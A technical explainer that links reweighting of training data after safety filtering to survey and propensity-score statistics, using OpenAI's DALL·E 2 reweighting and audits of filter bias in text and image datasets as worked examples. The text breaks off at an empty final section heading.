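# Reweighting Training Data after Safety Filtering: Lessons from Propensity Score Practice

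## Safety filters, importance weights and propensity scores

Generative AI models learn to produce images or text by imitating large collections of examples, many of them from the internet. Before training, developers often run a safety filter to remove examples of things they don't want the model to produce, such as graphic violence. The filter is a rule or a classifier (a model that sorts examples into categories). Filters also remove harmless material, and they remove more of some kinds than of others. Reweighting changes how much each remaining example counts in training, so that the mix of subjects moves back towards what it was before filtering, without restoring the removed examples. Statisticians have done nearly the same calculation since the 1950s, first for surveys and later for medical studies, and have long documented the ways it goes wrong.

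Developers lose harmless material partly by choice. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post about an image generator, explains that the company set its filters to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, even though this meant losing many good ones, because a developer can always train a model on more data later, but removing what it has already learned is much harder. OpenAI reports that most of the images its filters removed broke no rule.

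If a filter removed a random tenth of every kind of image, the training set would shrink but its mix would stay the same. Filtering distorts the mix when the keep rate, the share of original examples of a given kind that the filter keeps, differs between kinds. A generative model is trained to match the distribution of its training data, so a subject that loses more than its share of examples will also appear less often in the model's output.

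### Cats and dogs

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a toy dataset that is half cat photos and half dog photos. The filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. If the dataset has 1,000 photos, the filter keeps 250 of cats and 125 of dogs, so two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. A model trained on them will probably draw cats about twice as often as dogs.

The overall keep rate, written S, is 375/1,000 = 0.375. To undo the shift, divide S by the keep rate of each kind:

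- cats: 0.375 / 0.50 = 0.75
- dogs: 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5

The developer multiplies each photo's training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) by a weight, which is 0.75 for cats and 1.5 for dogs. The 250 cat photos then count as 250 × 0.75 = 187.5 photos and the 125 dog photos as 125 × 1.5 = 187.5, which restores the even split.

OpenAI's version doubles the loss on every dog and leaves the loss on cats unchanged. Its weights of 1 and 2 have the same ratio as 0.75 and 1.5, so they restore the same mix but make the total loss a third larger. Dividing 1 by the keep rate, without S, gives weights of 2 for cats and 4 for dogs, which bring the weighted count back to the full 1,000. Including S makes the weights average one over the retained data, which keeps the loss at its usual size.

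### Weights from a classifier

The weight used above is called the density ratio, p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how common an example x is in the target distribution and q(x) is how common it is in the retained data. Dogs make up half of the target and a third of the retained photos, so their weight is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5, as before.

The ratio works because q cancels. If ℓ(x) is the loss on example x, the average weighted loss over the retained data is

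Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(x),

which is the average loss over the target. Machine learning researchers call this importance weighting, and Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace it through a dozen or so uses. For data that went through a selection step they give the weight as the overall probability of selection divided by the probability of selection given x. With the original data as the target, that is S divided by the keep rate again.

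Counting is easy with two kinds of photo, but not with hundreds of millions of images, hardly any two of them alike. Estimating p and q separately and then dividing tends to produce unstable answers. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression* (Hines and Miles, 2025) points out that this instability grows with the number of features. A classifier can avoid the problem by learning the ratio without learning either density.

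Draw equal numbers of examples from the target and from the retained data, mix them, and train a classifier to tell which set each example came from. Let c be the probability it assigns to "target" for an example x. Among the mixed examples, copies of x arrive from the target in proportion to p(x) and from the retained data in proportion to q(x). The usual loss for training classifiers, cross-entropy, is then proportional at x to

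−p(x) log c − q(x) log(1 − c).

The slope of this expression is zero where p(x)/c = q(x)/(1 − c). Rearranged, that says

c/(1 − c) = p(x)/q(x).

The odds that an ideal classifier assigns to "target" equal the density ratio. For a dog photo, the classifier gives c = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, so the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For a cat photo, it gives 3/7, so the odds are 0.75. In OpenAI's example, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

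If the two samples differ in size, the odds need a correction. Suppose the developer uses all 1,000 original photos and all 375 retained ones. The raw odds that a dog photo comes from the original set are then 500 to 125, or 4. Multiplying by 375/1,000 brings them back to 1.5.

Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) used these odds in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* to train image generators on a large biased dataset, with a small, more representative one as the reference. OpenAI cites their work as the model for its own reweighting. They recommend checking on held-out data that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that of the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.6, about 60% come from the target. They call this check necessary but insufficient. For example, on balanced samples, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives every photo a weight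 of 1.

### The same arithmetic in statistics

In 1952 the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published a general technique for samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. Their estimator of a population total divides each sampled value by its unit's probability of selection and adds up the results. Suppose a survey includes a household with probability 1/4. The household's income counts four times when it is in the sample and zero times when it isn't. On average the household contributes its own income, so the estimate of the total is unbiased. The weights of 2 and 4 for cats and dogs are Horvitz–Thompson weights. Choi and colleagues credit the 1952 paper for the idea behind their weighted loss, which links DALL·E 2 to survey sampling through two citations.

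A survey designer chooses the selection probabilities. In most medical data nobody does: doctors and patients decide who has surgery, and the people who have it differ from the people who do not. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, gave a name to the missing quantity. The propensity score is the probability that a unit receives the treatment, given its observed covariates (the characteristics that investigators measured before treatment):

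e(x) = pr(z = 1 | x),

where z is 1 for treated units and 0 for the rest. They proved that adjusting for this single number is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed covariates, however many there are. Their own applications were matching, grouping and regression adjustment. Weighting by the inverse of the score came into observational studies a few years later, in a 1987 paper by Rosenbaum, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

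The textbook reprints data from another study by Rosenbaum and Rubin that illustrates such weights. They compared heart bypass surgery with drug treatment in 1,515 patients, estimated each patient's propensity score from 74 covariates, and sorted the patients by score into five groups of 303. In the lowest group, only 26 had surgery, so each needs a weight of about 11.7 for them to represent all 303. Those 26 patients therefore carry a fifth of the total weight in the estimate for surgery. In the highest group, 234 had surgery, and each needs a weight of only 1.3.

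For a safety filter, "treated" becomes "kept", and the rest of the vocabulary carries over as follows.

| Surveys and medical studies | Filtered training data |
|---|---|
| Person or household | Image or document |
| Sampled, or treated | Kept by the filter |
| Covariates | Features, written φ |
| Inclusion probability, or propensity score | Keep rate |
| Survey answer, or medical outcome | Training loss |
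| Population of interest | Target distribution |

Features here are the description of an example that the reweighting classifier receives, such as a list of numbers summarising an image. This classifier is separate from the safety filter. It compares the original data with the retained data, whereas a textbook propensity model would compare the retained data with the removed data, but algebra converts one comparison into the other. With equal samples and the original data as target, the classifier's odds, c/(1 − c), equal S divided by the keep rate, so the keep rate is S(1 − c)/c. For dogs that gives 0.375 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.25, which is the correct keep rate. Epidemiologists also use odds when they apply a trial's result to a different population. In the inverse odds weighting that *Transporting* describes, each participant's weight is the inverse of their odds of belonging to the study.

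### What weighting needs

Weighting gives the right answer only under three conditions, and a filter can break any of them.

Overlap, also called positivity, means that every kind of example in the target has some chance of being kept. If the filter removed every dog, the formula would divide by zero, and no weighting of the remaining cats could make up for the missing dogs. Rosenbaum and Rubin require a propensity score strictly between 0 and 1 because they compare treated with untreated units. Reweighting requires only that the probability of being kept be above 0. It can equal 1, because images that the filter never removes cause no difficulty. Hines and Miles warn that overlap is a strong assumption when the data have many dimensions, and that even when it holds in principle, a finite sample may contain almost no examples from some region where the target has many.

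The features must also capture enough about the selection that, among examples with the same features, whether the filter kept an example is unrelated to the loss on it. Suppose half of the 500 dogs are on beaches, and the filter, which mistakes sand for skin, removes 90% of the beach dogs and 60% of the others. It still removes 75% of dogs overall, leaving 25 beach dogs and 100 others. If the features record only "dog", every dog gets a weight of 1.5. This restores the even split with cats, but beach dogs are now a fifth of all dogs instead of half. The corresponding assumption in causal inference is that investigators have measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes this assumption as fundamentally untestable.

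Even with overlap and good features, the weights are accurate only if the selection model estimates keep rates accurately. Errors in these estimates distort the weights most where keep rates are low. Estimating a keep rate of 0.50 as 0.51 changes the weight by 2%, but estimating 0.02 as 0.01 doubles it.

### Where the analogy breaks

A developer can partly check an assumption that a medical statistician cannot test. Rosenbaum and Rubin describe estimating causal effects as, in a sense, a missing data problem, because nobody ever learns how a patient who took medicine would have done after surgery. The developer wrote the filter and can keep the removed data, so it can count the beach dogs there and compute new features for the removed images if the old ones turn out to be too crude. It can also run a trained model on harmless removed images and measure the loss, which is the kind of outcome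 the statistician cannot observe.

Knowing the filter exactly is not enough to produce useful weights. The propensity score is also known in a randomised trial, but there chance decides each assignment. A typical safety filter always keeps or always removes a given image, so each image's keep rate is either 1 or 0. Weights based on these rates would be equal for every retained image and correct nothing. Keep rates between 0 and 1 apply to groups of similar images, and someone has to judge which images count as similar because no statistical theorem determines this.

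Training also has a different purpose from a survey or a clinical study, which estimates one number, or a few, with a standard error attached. Training produces a model that people will ask about thousands of subjects, and errors in the weights that would cancel out in a single average can still distort what the model learns about a rare subject. The "outcome" in training is the loss on an image, which changes as the model learns, whereas a patient's recovery is a fixed fact. The cancellation of q holds for any fixed setting of the model's parameters, but it does not describe how training moves from one setting to the next.

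A survey statistician wants the sample to represent everyone who was left out, but a developer wants the retained data to represent only the harmless images that the filter removed by mistake, not the violent and sexual ones it was meant to remove. A reweighting classifier that compares original with retained data cannot separate these two groups. It gives more weight to retained images that resemble any kind of image the filter has made rarer, including the violent and sexual kinds.

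## What filters have changed, and how OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's data

A developer can correct the shift that a filter causes only after someone has measured it. Finding the keep rate for each kind of example requires counting those examples in both the original and the retained data. Companies rarely publish either count, so most of the public evidence comes from researchers who run published filters on public web data, and most of that evidence concerns text.

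### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models, then tested seven filters on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They drew five samples of about 100,000 English documents each. They used software to pick out people's names, then looked these up in Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, 21.5% of them of women.

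One of the seven filters, named after the photo agency Shutterstock, removes any sentence that contains a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Among people from former colonies and from minorities with roots there, it removed 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of the mentions of men. A second word list, aimed at racist and misogynist language, and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group. However, one of the classifiers, profanity-check, removed 0.89% of the mentions of Western women and only 0.21% of the mentions of Western men.

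These gaps barely changed the overall mix. After the Shutterstock list, women's share of the mentions fell from 21.5% to 21.2%. The other two filters select for quality, not safety, and had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. One favours pages that resemble those Reddit users link to and upvote. It removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of the mentions of Western women, which raised women's share to 24.7%. It was a poor safety filter, since it kept 69% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. A developer that compares its raw crawl with its final training set would therefore mostly measure the effect of the quality filter. To isolate the effect of the safety filter, it has to compare the data immediately before and after that step.

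Some of the gap between women and men is intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the safety filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the top five for Western women in the samples. The men whose mentions the filters removed had much the same occupations as men in general. Removal rates alone don't show how much of the gap is intended and how much is mistaken. The counts also include only people who are named in a text and listed in Wikidata, so references such as "the nurse" or "her sister" are not counted.

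Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that another toxicity classifier flagged, so weights that correct for one filter may be wrong for another.

### The same list on another kind of text

The Shutterstock list had a much larger effect on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied C4, a large collection of web text available with and without the list applied. The list cut the number of documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a keep rate of 63%. It cut the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a keep rate of 92%. The remaining African American Language documents would therefore need a weight of about 1.47 to regain their original share. The effect was probably larger partly because a single listed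 word removed a whole document, and a long document has many chances to contain one.

If a developer applied that weight, much of the extra weight would go to text that isn't in the dialect. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics read samples of the labelled documents and, at every level of probability the dialect classifier assigned, found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Filtering also changed the mix of features within the dialect. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering and much less frequent afterwards. As with the dogs on beaches, one weight for the whole group cannot restore the original mix.

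Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language texts lower average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. Average scores alone do not show what share of texts would be kept, because that depends on where a developer sets the threshold. The White Mainstream English texts were also about 50% longer on average, which could explain some of the difference in scores.

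### When a flag rate is not a removal rate

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers once a language model is in use. Two linguistics students marked which of 500 sentences from Common Crawl they would remove, and they agreed 85% of the time. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. For example, a toxicity classifier had flagged a plain description of how to examine a wart. The researchers chose extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so 88.5% probably overstates the share of mistakes in an ordinary crawl.

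The audit's figures for different groups are easy to misread. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mention women and 47.3% of those that mention men, which seems to contradict the 4.2% and 2.3% in the earlier study. The difference lies in the denominator. Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Such a rate says nothing about how often a filter removes an ordinary sentence about women, and it can even put two groups in the wrong order, as this invented example shows:

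| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the original data | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by at least one filter | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged by the word list | 60 | 90 |
| Word list's rate among flagged sentences | 60% | 45% |
| Word list's true removal rate | 6% | 9% |

The same caution applies to the audit's figure for Central America. Of the sentences in the flagged set that mention the region, 99.3% contained a word on the Shutterstock list. This does not show that the list removes nearly everything written about the region.

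### Images, and a common scale

There is less evidence for images. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited another quality filter, used for DataComp, a public collection of images with captions. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to keep the 30% of pairs in which caption and image match best. Face-analysis software labelled about 11,000 images that each showed one face. There were 42% more male than female faces before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Among the young, however, the filter kept a larger share of girls than of boys. Correcting for gender alone would therefore worsen the imbalance among the young.

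Ratios of keep rates make these results comparable. If a filter keeps 90% of one kind of data and 60% of another, the second kind needs 1.5 times the weight of the first, whatever the overall keep rate.

| Filter | First kind / second kind | Keep rates | Weight of first kind relative to second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list, by sentence | Western women / Western men | 95.8% / 97.7% | 1.02 | Stranisci and Hardmeier |
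| Quality classifier for text | Western women / Western men | 66.9% / 55.4% | 0.83 | Stranisci and Hardmeier |
| Shutterstock list, by document | African American Language / all documents | 62.8% / 92.4% | 1.47 | Deas and colleagues |
| CLIP quality filter for images | Female faces / male faces | about 25% / about 29% | 1.15 | Hong and colleagues |

The groups in the table are broad, so narrower groups within them, such as articles about sex education or photographs of swimmers, could have far lower keep rates without changing the averages much.

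### Filters for dangerous knowledge

A newer type of filter is meant to prevent language models from learning about particular subjects, such as how to make biological weapons. These filters can remove a larger share of the data than older filters, and the text they remove by mistake is mostly about closely related subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built a list of 6,178 biological terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of those on the target subject (its recall). Its precision, the share of flagged documents that belonged to the target subject, was 58% on a test set of scientific papers and 44% on a set that also included web pages. Precision may differ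 on the real training data, which has a different mix of documents, but O'Brien and colleagues conclude that false positives are probably common.

They also tried a gentler filter in the final stage, which removed a document only if a classifier also gave it a high enough score. This filter removed 4.96% of the documents, including an article about oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, both of which mention COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. Many of these removals resulted from the low threshold, which was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another version, the researchers raised the threshold to 0.5, and the filter removed 2.02% of the final-stage documents. The classifier had therefore scored more than half of the documents removed at the lower threshold as more likely harmless than not.

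Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They ranked the documents in an educational web collection by medical content and removed the highest-ranking ones, which contained 20% of all tokens (the word fragments that language models read). For their measurements they labelled only the highest-ranking 5% as medical, so about three quarters of what they removed fell below their threshold for medical text. Filtering mainly hurt performance on biology, the subject nearest to medicine. In their largest model, it raised the loss on correct answers by 0.44 for biology questions but only 0.03 for questions about other subjects.

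Anthropic has published less about what its own filter removed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. The paper does not give the share of documents removed or a false-positive rate on real documents.

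They did test the classifier on documents that another model had written for the purpose, where it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.94 out of 1. This result may not carry over to the web. A different classifier scored higher on the artificial documents, at 0.96, but when the researchers added it as a second stage, the model's score on the dangerous questions rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

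Removing less data is one way to reduce the damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This weakened a model's medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to its other abilities. Token filtering leaves less damage for reweighting to correct, but it can keep part of a document, so keep rates and weights would have to apply to passages or tokens.

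### How OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's images

OpenAI's 2022 post on DALL·E 2 describes how the company built its filters and then corrected for their effects. The company defined which violent and sexual images it wanted to remove, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, and trained a classifier on them. To reduce false alarms, it had people label images that the current classifier had flagged. To catch images that the classifier missed, it trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which unsafe images they tended to get wrong. It then searched the unlabelled data for similar images and had people label those too.

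The final filters, which OpenAI had tuned for recall over precision, removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images.

To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the data the filters retained. The second model produced less graphic material when users asked for it, as intended. But it drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the model trained on the original data drew more men than women. OpenAI suggests this may be because the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and because the filters themselves were biased.

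OpenAI then looked for the shift in the captions, which provided a separate measure because the filters had used only the images. It compared the frequency of a handful of chosen words before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

On the scale used above, captions with "woman" would need about 1.09 times the weight of captions with "man". If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have dropped from 50% to about 48%. This modest change does not explain the "ceo" result by itself. Either the filters removed a far larger share of the images that could have taught the model to draw a woman as a chief executive, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance in its data. Counts of single words cannot distinguish these explanations, but counts of combinations, such as "woman" with "ceo" or "office", would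 have helped.

### How OpenAI computed and tested the weights

To compute the weights, OpenAI adapted the method of Choi and colleagues and used the odds from a reweighting classifier, without having to decide in advance which subjects needed correcting. The classifier was a linear probe on a small CLIP model, so it learned only how much each of CLIP's numbers for an image should count. OpenAI chose such a simple model so that it would respond to broad categories and not reproduce the filter's decisions.

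The post does not work out what size of weight to expect, but the 5% figure gives an idea. With an overall keep rate S of 0.95, an ideal reweighting classifier would give these results, where each weight is again S divided by the keep rate:

| Keep rate of this kind of image | Probability of "original" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.487 | 0.95 |
| 86% | 0.525 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.655 | 1.9 |
| 24% | 0.80 | 4 |
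| 5% | 0.95 | 19 |

A correct weight is at least 0.95, because a keep rate cannot exceed 100%. Most images should have weights close to this minimum, since 95% of the original data was retained and the two samples look nearly the same. Weights have no fixed upper limit. OpenAI's illustrative weight of 4 corresponds to a kind of image that lost about three quarters of its examples. For a kind of image with a keep rate of 5%, an error that moves the probability from 0.95 to 0.96 raises the weight from 19 to 24.

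OpenAI tested the weights in two ways. First, it fine-tuned the GLIDE model already trained on the retained data, continuing its training with the weights applied. On the prompts that had exposed the bias, the model then behaved much more like the one trained on the original data. The post gives no figures for this and reports no comparison with a model that used the weights from the start, so it is unclear whether brief fine-tuning at the end works as well as weighting throughout.

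Second, the company repeated the caption count, this time counting each word by the weight of its image. The post lists the two words in a different order here than before, which makes the result easy to reverse. It pairs the new reductions of 1% and −1% with the old ones of 14% and 6%, in that order, and the earlier passage clearly assigns 14% to "woman". So the correct reading is:

| Word in caption | Reduction after filtering | Reduction after reweighting |
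|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 14% | 1% |
| "man" | 6% | −1% (a slight increase) |

Filtering had raised the frequency of "man" relative to "woman" by about 9%, and reweighting reduced that increase to about 2%. This is good evidence that the weights captured something real, because the reweighting classifier used only images and the test used only text. However, the test covered only a few words that OpenAI picked by hand, and the shift shrank for most of them, not all. It also tested only the weights, not a model trained with them.

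### What the DALL·E 2 post leaves out

OpenAI does not publish the distribution of the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether the correction came from many images with weights of 1.1 or from a few with weights of 19. In the second case, the trained model would depend heavily on a small number of images. The post mentions no cap on the weights.

OpenAI also reports no test of whether unsafe output returned. It found less graphic material in a comparison made before reweighting. The weights then increased the influence of retained images that resembled the removed ones, probably including some unsafe images that the filters had missed. Repeating the comparison with the same prompts and the fine-tuned model would have shown whether this brought unsafe output back.

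Later work makes the gap more important. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on no unsafe images still produce some unsafe output, and that the rate was 23.1% when the training images were real rather than synthetic. Fine-tuning the models on exclusively safe images raised the unsafe rate in every case. The study did not cover reweighting, but OpenAI also fine-tuned a filtered model on filtered data, so the low rate of graphic output it measured before fine-tuning may not have lasted.

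### The public record since 2022

Research papers since mid-2025 do not appear to describe any other developer reweighting its data after a safety filter. Companies may have described the practice elsewhere, or may use it without saying so. Technical reports often give little detail about filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal information from a language model's training data, but its section on filtering does not give the share of data removed or mention any correction for the resulting shift in the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found in their survey that few developers had tried to limit the effect of filters on the representation of minorities, and that recent reports disclosed less about filtering than earlier ones.

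Some researchers replace the documents their filters remove. Chen and colleagues, for example, drew on a larger pool of documents to make their filtered dataset as large as the unfiltered one. This restores the size of the data but not the mix, because the added documents have passed through the same filter.

O'Brien and colleagues came closer to reweighting. In the final stage of training, they replaced the removed documents with ones that contained terms from their list but had passed the classifier, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. In effect, this gave extra weight to the harmless documents that most resembled the removed ones. But they did this for one broad category and didn't estimate a density ratio, so the balance between, say, virology and plant biology could still have shifted.

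## Deciding which distribution to restore

A reweighting classifier compares two sets of examples, and its odds estimate the density ratio between them. One set is the retained data and the other is a sample from the target distribution, so the developer chooses the target by choosing the second set, even if nobody discusses the choice. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI used a sample of the original data because it wanted the retained images to match the unfiltered distribution.

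Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, recommend choosing in advance the class of estimand (the quantity a study aims to estimate, including the population it refers to) and treating results for any other population only as a check on the main result. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) warns that a weighting method may estimate something other than what the analyst expected, and advises analysts to ask first what they are weighting for.

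### Exact weights correct nothing

Let s(x) be the probability that the filter keeps example x. The retained data contain x in proportion to p(x)s(x), and dividing by the overall keep rate S makes these proportions add up to one:

q(x) = p(x)s(x)/S.

The density ratio, with the original data as target, is therefore

p(x)/q(x) = S/s(x).

In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) derive the same weight from Bayes' formula, assuming that every example has a nonzero chance of selection. They note that a developer needs s(x) only for the examples it trains on.

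A typical safety filter breaks that assumption. It scores each image and removes those above a fixed threshold, so s(x) is either 0 or 1. Every retained image has s(x) = 1 and therefore a weight of S. If the filter keeps 95% of the data, every weight is 0.95. Multiplying every loss by the same number leaves the filtered mix unchanged.

Correct weights should average one over the retained data, but these average 0.95. The missing 5% belongs to the removed images, which no retained image represents. Survey statisticians call this under-coverage, meaning that part of the population has no chance of entering the sample. *Construction of Weights in Surveys* (Haziza and Beaumont, 2017) describes it as common in practice.

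### What coarse features restore

Weights become useful when the developer calculates keep rates for groups of similar images. Write P(keep | φ) for the share of original images with features φ that the filter keeps, and give each retained image the weight S/P(keep | φ). The weighted data then have the distribution

q(x) · S/P(keep | φ) = p(x)s(x)/P(keep | φ) = p(φ) · p(x | φ, kept).

The first factor, p(φ), is the original frequency of the features, so each kind of image regains its old share. The second factor is the mix of images within that kind after filtering, which the weights don't change. Suppose the features record only "person on a beach", and the filter removed most of the sunbathers but few of the surfers in wetsuits. After weighting, beach photos are as common as before, but surfers make up most of the share that sunbathers used to have.

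National statistical offices do the same when people fail to answer a survey. Haziza and Beaumont describe how these offices drop the nonrespondents and scale up the weights of the respondents to compensate. How much bias this removes depends on what the office knows about both groups. For a filter, that information is φ, which the developer can compute for both removed and retained images.

Look-alikes are perfect substitutes under an assumption called "missing at random", which the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that later authors had used the term inconsistently, and they set out several precise versions. For a filter that handles each image separately, the relevant one comes to

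P(keep | x, φ) = P(keep | φ) for every x.

This means that once the features are known, nothing else about the image affects its chance of being kept. A filter that removed a random tenth of all images would meet a stronger condition, "missing completely at random", in which the features don't matter either. According to *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, if the data are missing at random and the weighting model is correct, weighting the complete cases gives consistent estimates, which approach the right answer as the data grow.

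A threshold filter makes the assumption false. Two beach photos with identical features can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they differ in ways the features don't capture. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that Rubin's version of the assumption is untestable, but a developer that has stored the removed images can test it.

The developer should not want the assumption to be true, either. If it were, the filter would have removed images at random within each kind, leaving the same share of violations as before. The developer wants the assumption to hold among harmless images and fail for violations, because images of surfers, for example, are a poor replacement for images of sunbathers but a very good one for pornography.

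### How accurate weights can undo the filter

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 violate the developer's policy. The filter catches 99% of the violations, or 9,900, and also removes 40,000 harmless images. It keeps 950,100 images, so S = 0.9501. The 100 violations it missed make up about 0.01% of the retained data, compared with 1% of the original.

If the features separate violations from everything else, the keep rate for violations is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so each of the 100 gets a weight of 0.9501/0.01, or about 95. Together they count as 9,501 images out of a total weight of 950,100, which is exactly 1%. The weights are correct for the target, and they cancel the filter's effect on the share of violations.

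A better filter would not prevent this. If the filter catches a share r of the violations, the number that slip through is proportional to 1 − r, and each gets a weight of S/(1 − r), so their total weight does not depend on r. At a catch rate of 99.9%, ten violations slip through and each gets a weight of about 950. OpenAI likens a weight of 2 to repeating an image twice, and reports in the same post that the training images its earlier models had reproduced all had many near-duplicates in the training data. A model trained with weights of 950 might therefore learn to reproduce those ten violations almost exactly.

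Features rarely separate violations so cleanly. Suppose instead that all the violations and all the harmless images the filter removes belong to one broad category of images, those showing a lot of bare skin. The original data have 100,000 such images, 90,000 of them harmless. The filter keeps 50,100 of the 100,000, so weights based on the category alone are 0.9501/0.501, or about 1.9, for these images and 0.95 for all others.

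| Share of the data | Original | Retained, no weights | Weighted by category | Weighted by category and violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare skin, harmless | 9% | 5.3% | 9.98% | 9% |
| Bare skin, violating | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Everything else | 90% | 94.7% | 90% | 90% |

With the coarser weights, the category regains its 10% share, and the share of violations only doubles, to 0.02%. Because the category contains 50,000 harmless images and only 100 violations, the harmless images take over the share that violations used to have. Results with real features probably fall between those in the last two columns, since an image embedding detailed enough to distinguish a beach from an office is likely to capture nudity too. How coarse to make the features is a separate decision.

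### How unsafe output depends on the unsafe share

The damage from a 1% share of violations depends on how strongly a model responds to a small share of unsafe training images. To measure this, *No Safe Dose* trained the same image generator on sets of mostly synthetic images that differed in the share a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. The largest sets had about 8 million images. Each model then generated images for 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them meant to elicit unsafe output. Some measurements used a random 4,000 of these prompts.

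| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all 10,000 prompts | Unsafe output, 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| 0.6% | – | 18.4% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 25.5% | – |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 25.4% |

Unsafe output rises fastest when the share of unsafe training images is low. On the 4,000 prompts, the first 0.6 percentage points of unsafe images added 2.7 points of unsafe output, and the next 0.6 added 1.6. The rise from 0.01% to 1% in the example above therefore covers the steepest part of the curve. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring measurements gives about 19.4% unsafe output at a 1% share. Removing every unsafe image from the set with 1.2% lowered unsafe output by 4.4 points, and returning to 1% would reverse 3.8 points of that reduction.

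To reach 5% and 9.6%, the researchers repeated the 96,000 unsafe images they already had, about four and nine times on average, which has much the same effect as weights of four and nine. (They also evened out the mix of nine categories of harm, which weights would not necessarily do.)

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a set of 7.94 million and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. Unsafe images also come up more often during training when their share is larger, so to test whether this explained the effect, the researchers trained one model twice as long on the set with 0.6% unsafe images. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, though this was a single training run. Weighting raises the share of violations while their number stays the same, so it is little reassurance that the filter missed only a few. Still,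 the study tested nothing as extreme as 100 images with weights of 95, which have much less variety than 9,500 different images and might have less effect on the model.

Ordinary use would not reveal the effect of unsafe training images. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of the share of unsafe images in the training data. On the other 9,000 prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% with no unsafe training images to 29.2% with the largest share of them.

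The type of violation also mattered. In the set with 1.2% unsafe images, those images raised unsafe output by 4.1 points. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. A developer that can check only some types of violation before setting its target should probably start with nudity.

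### Candidate targets

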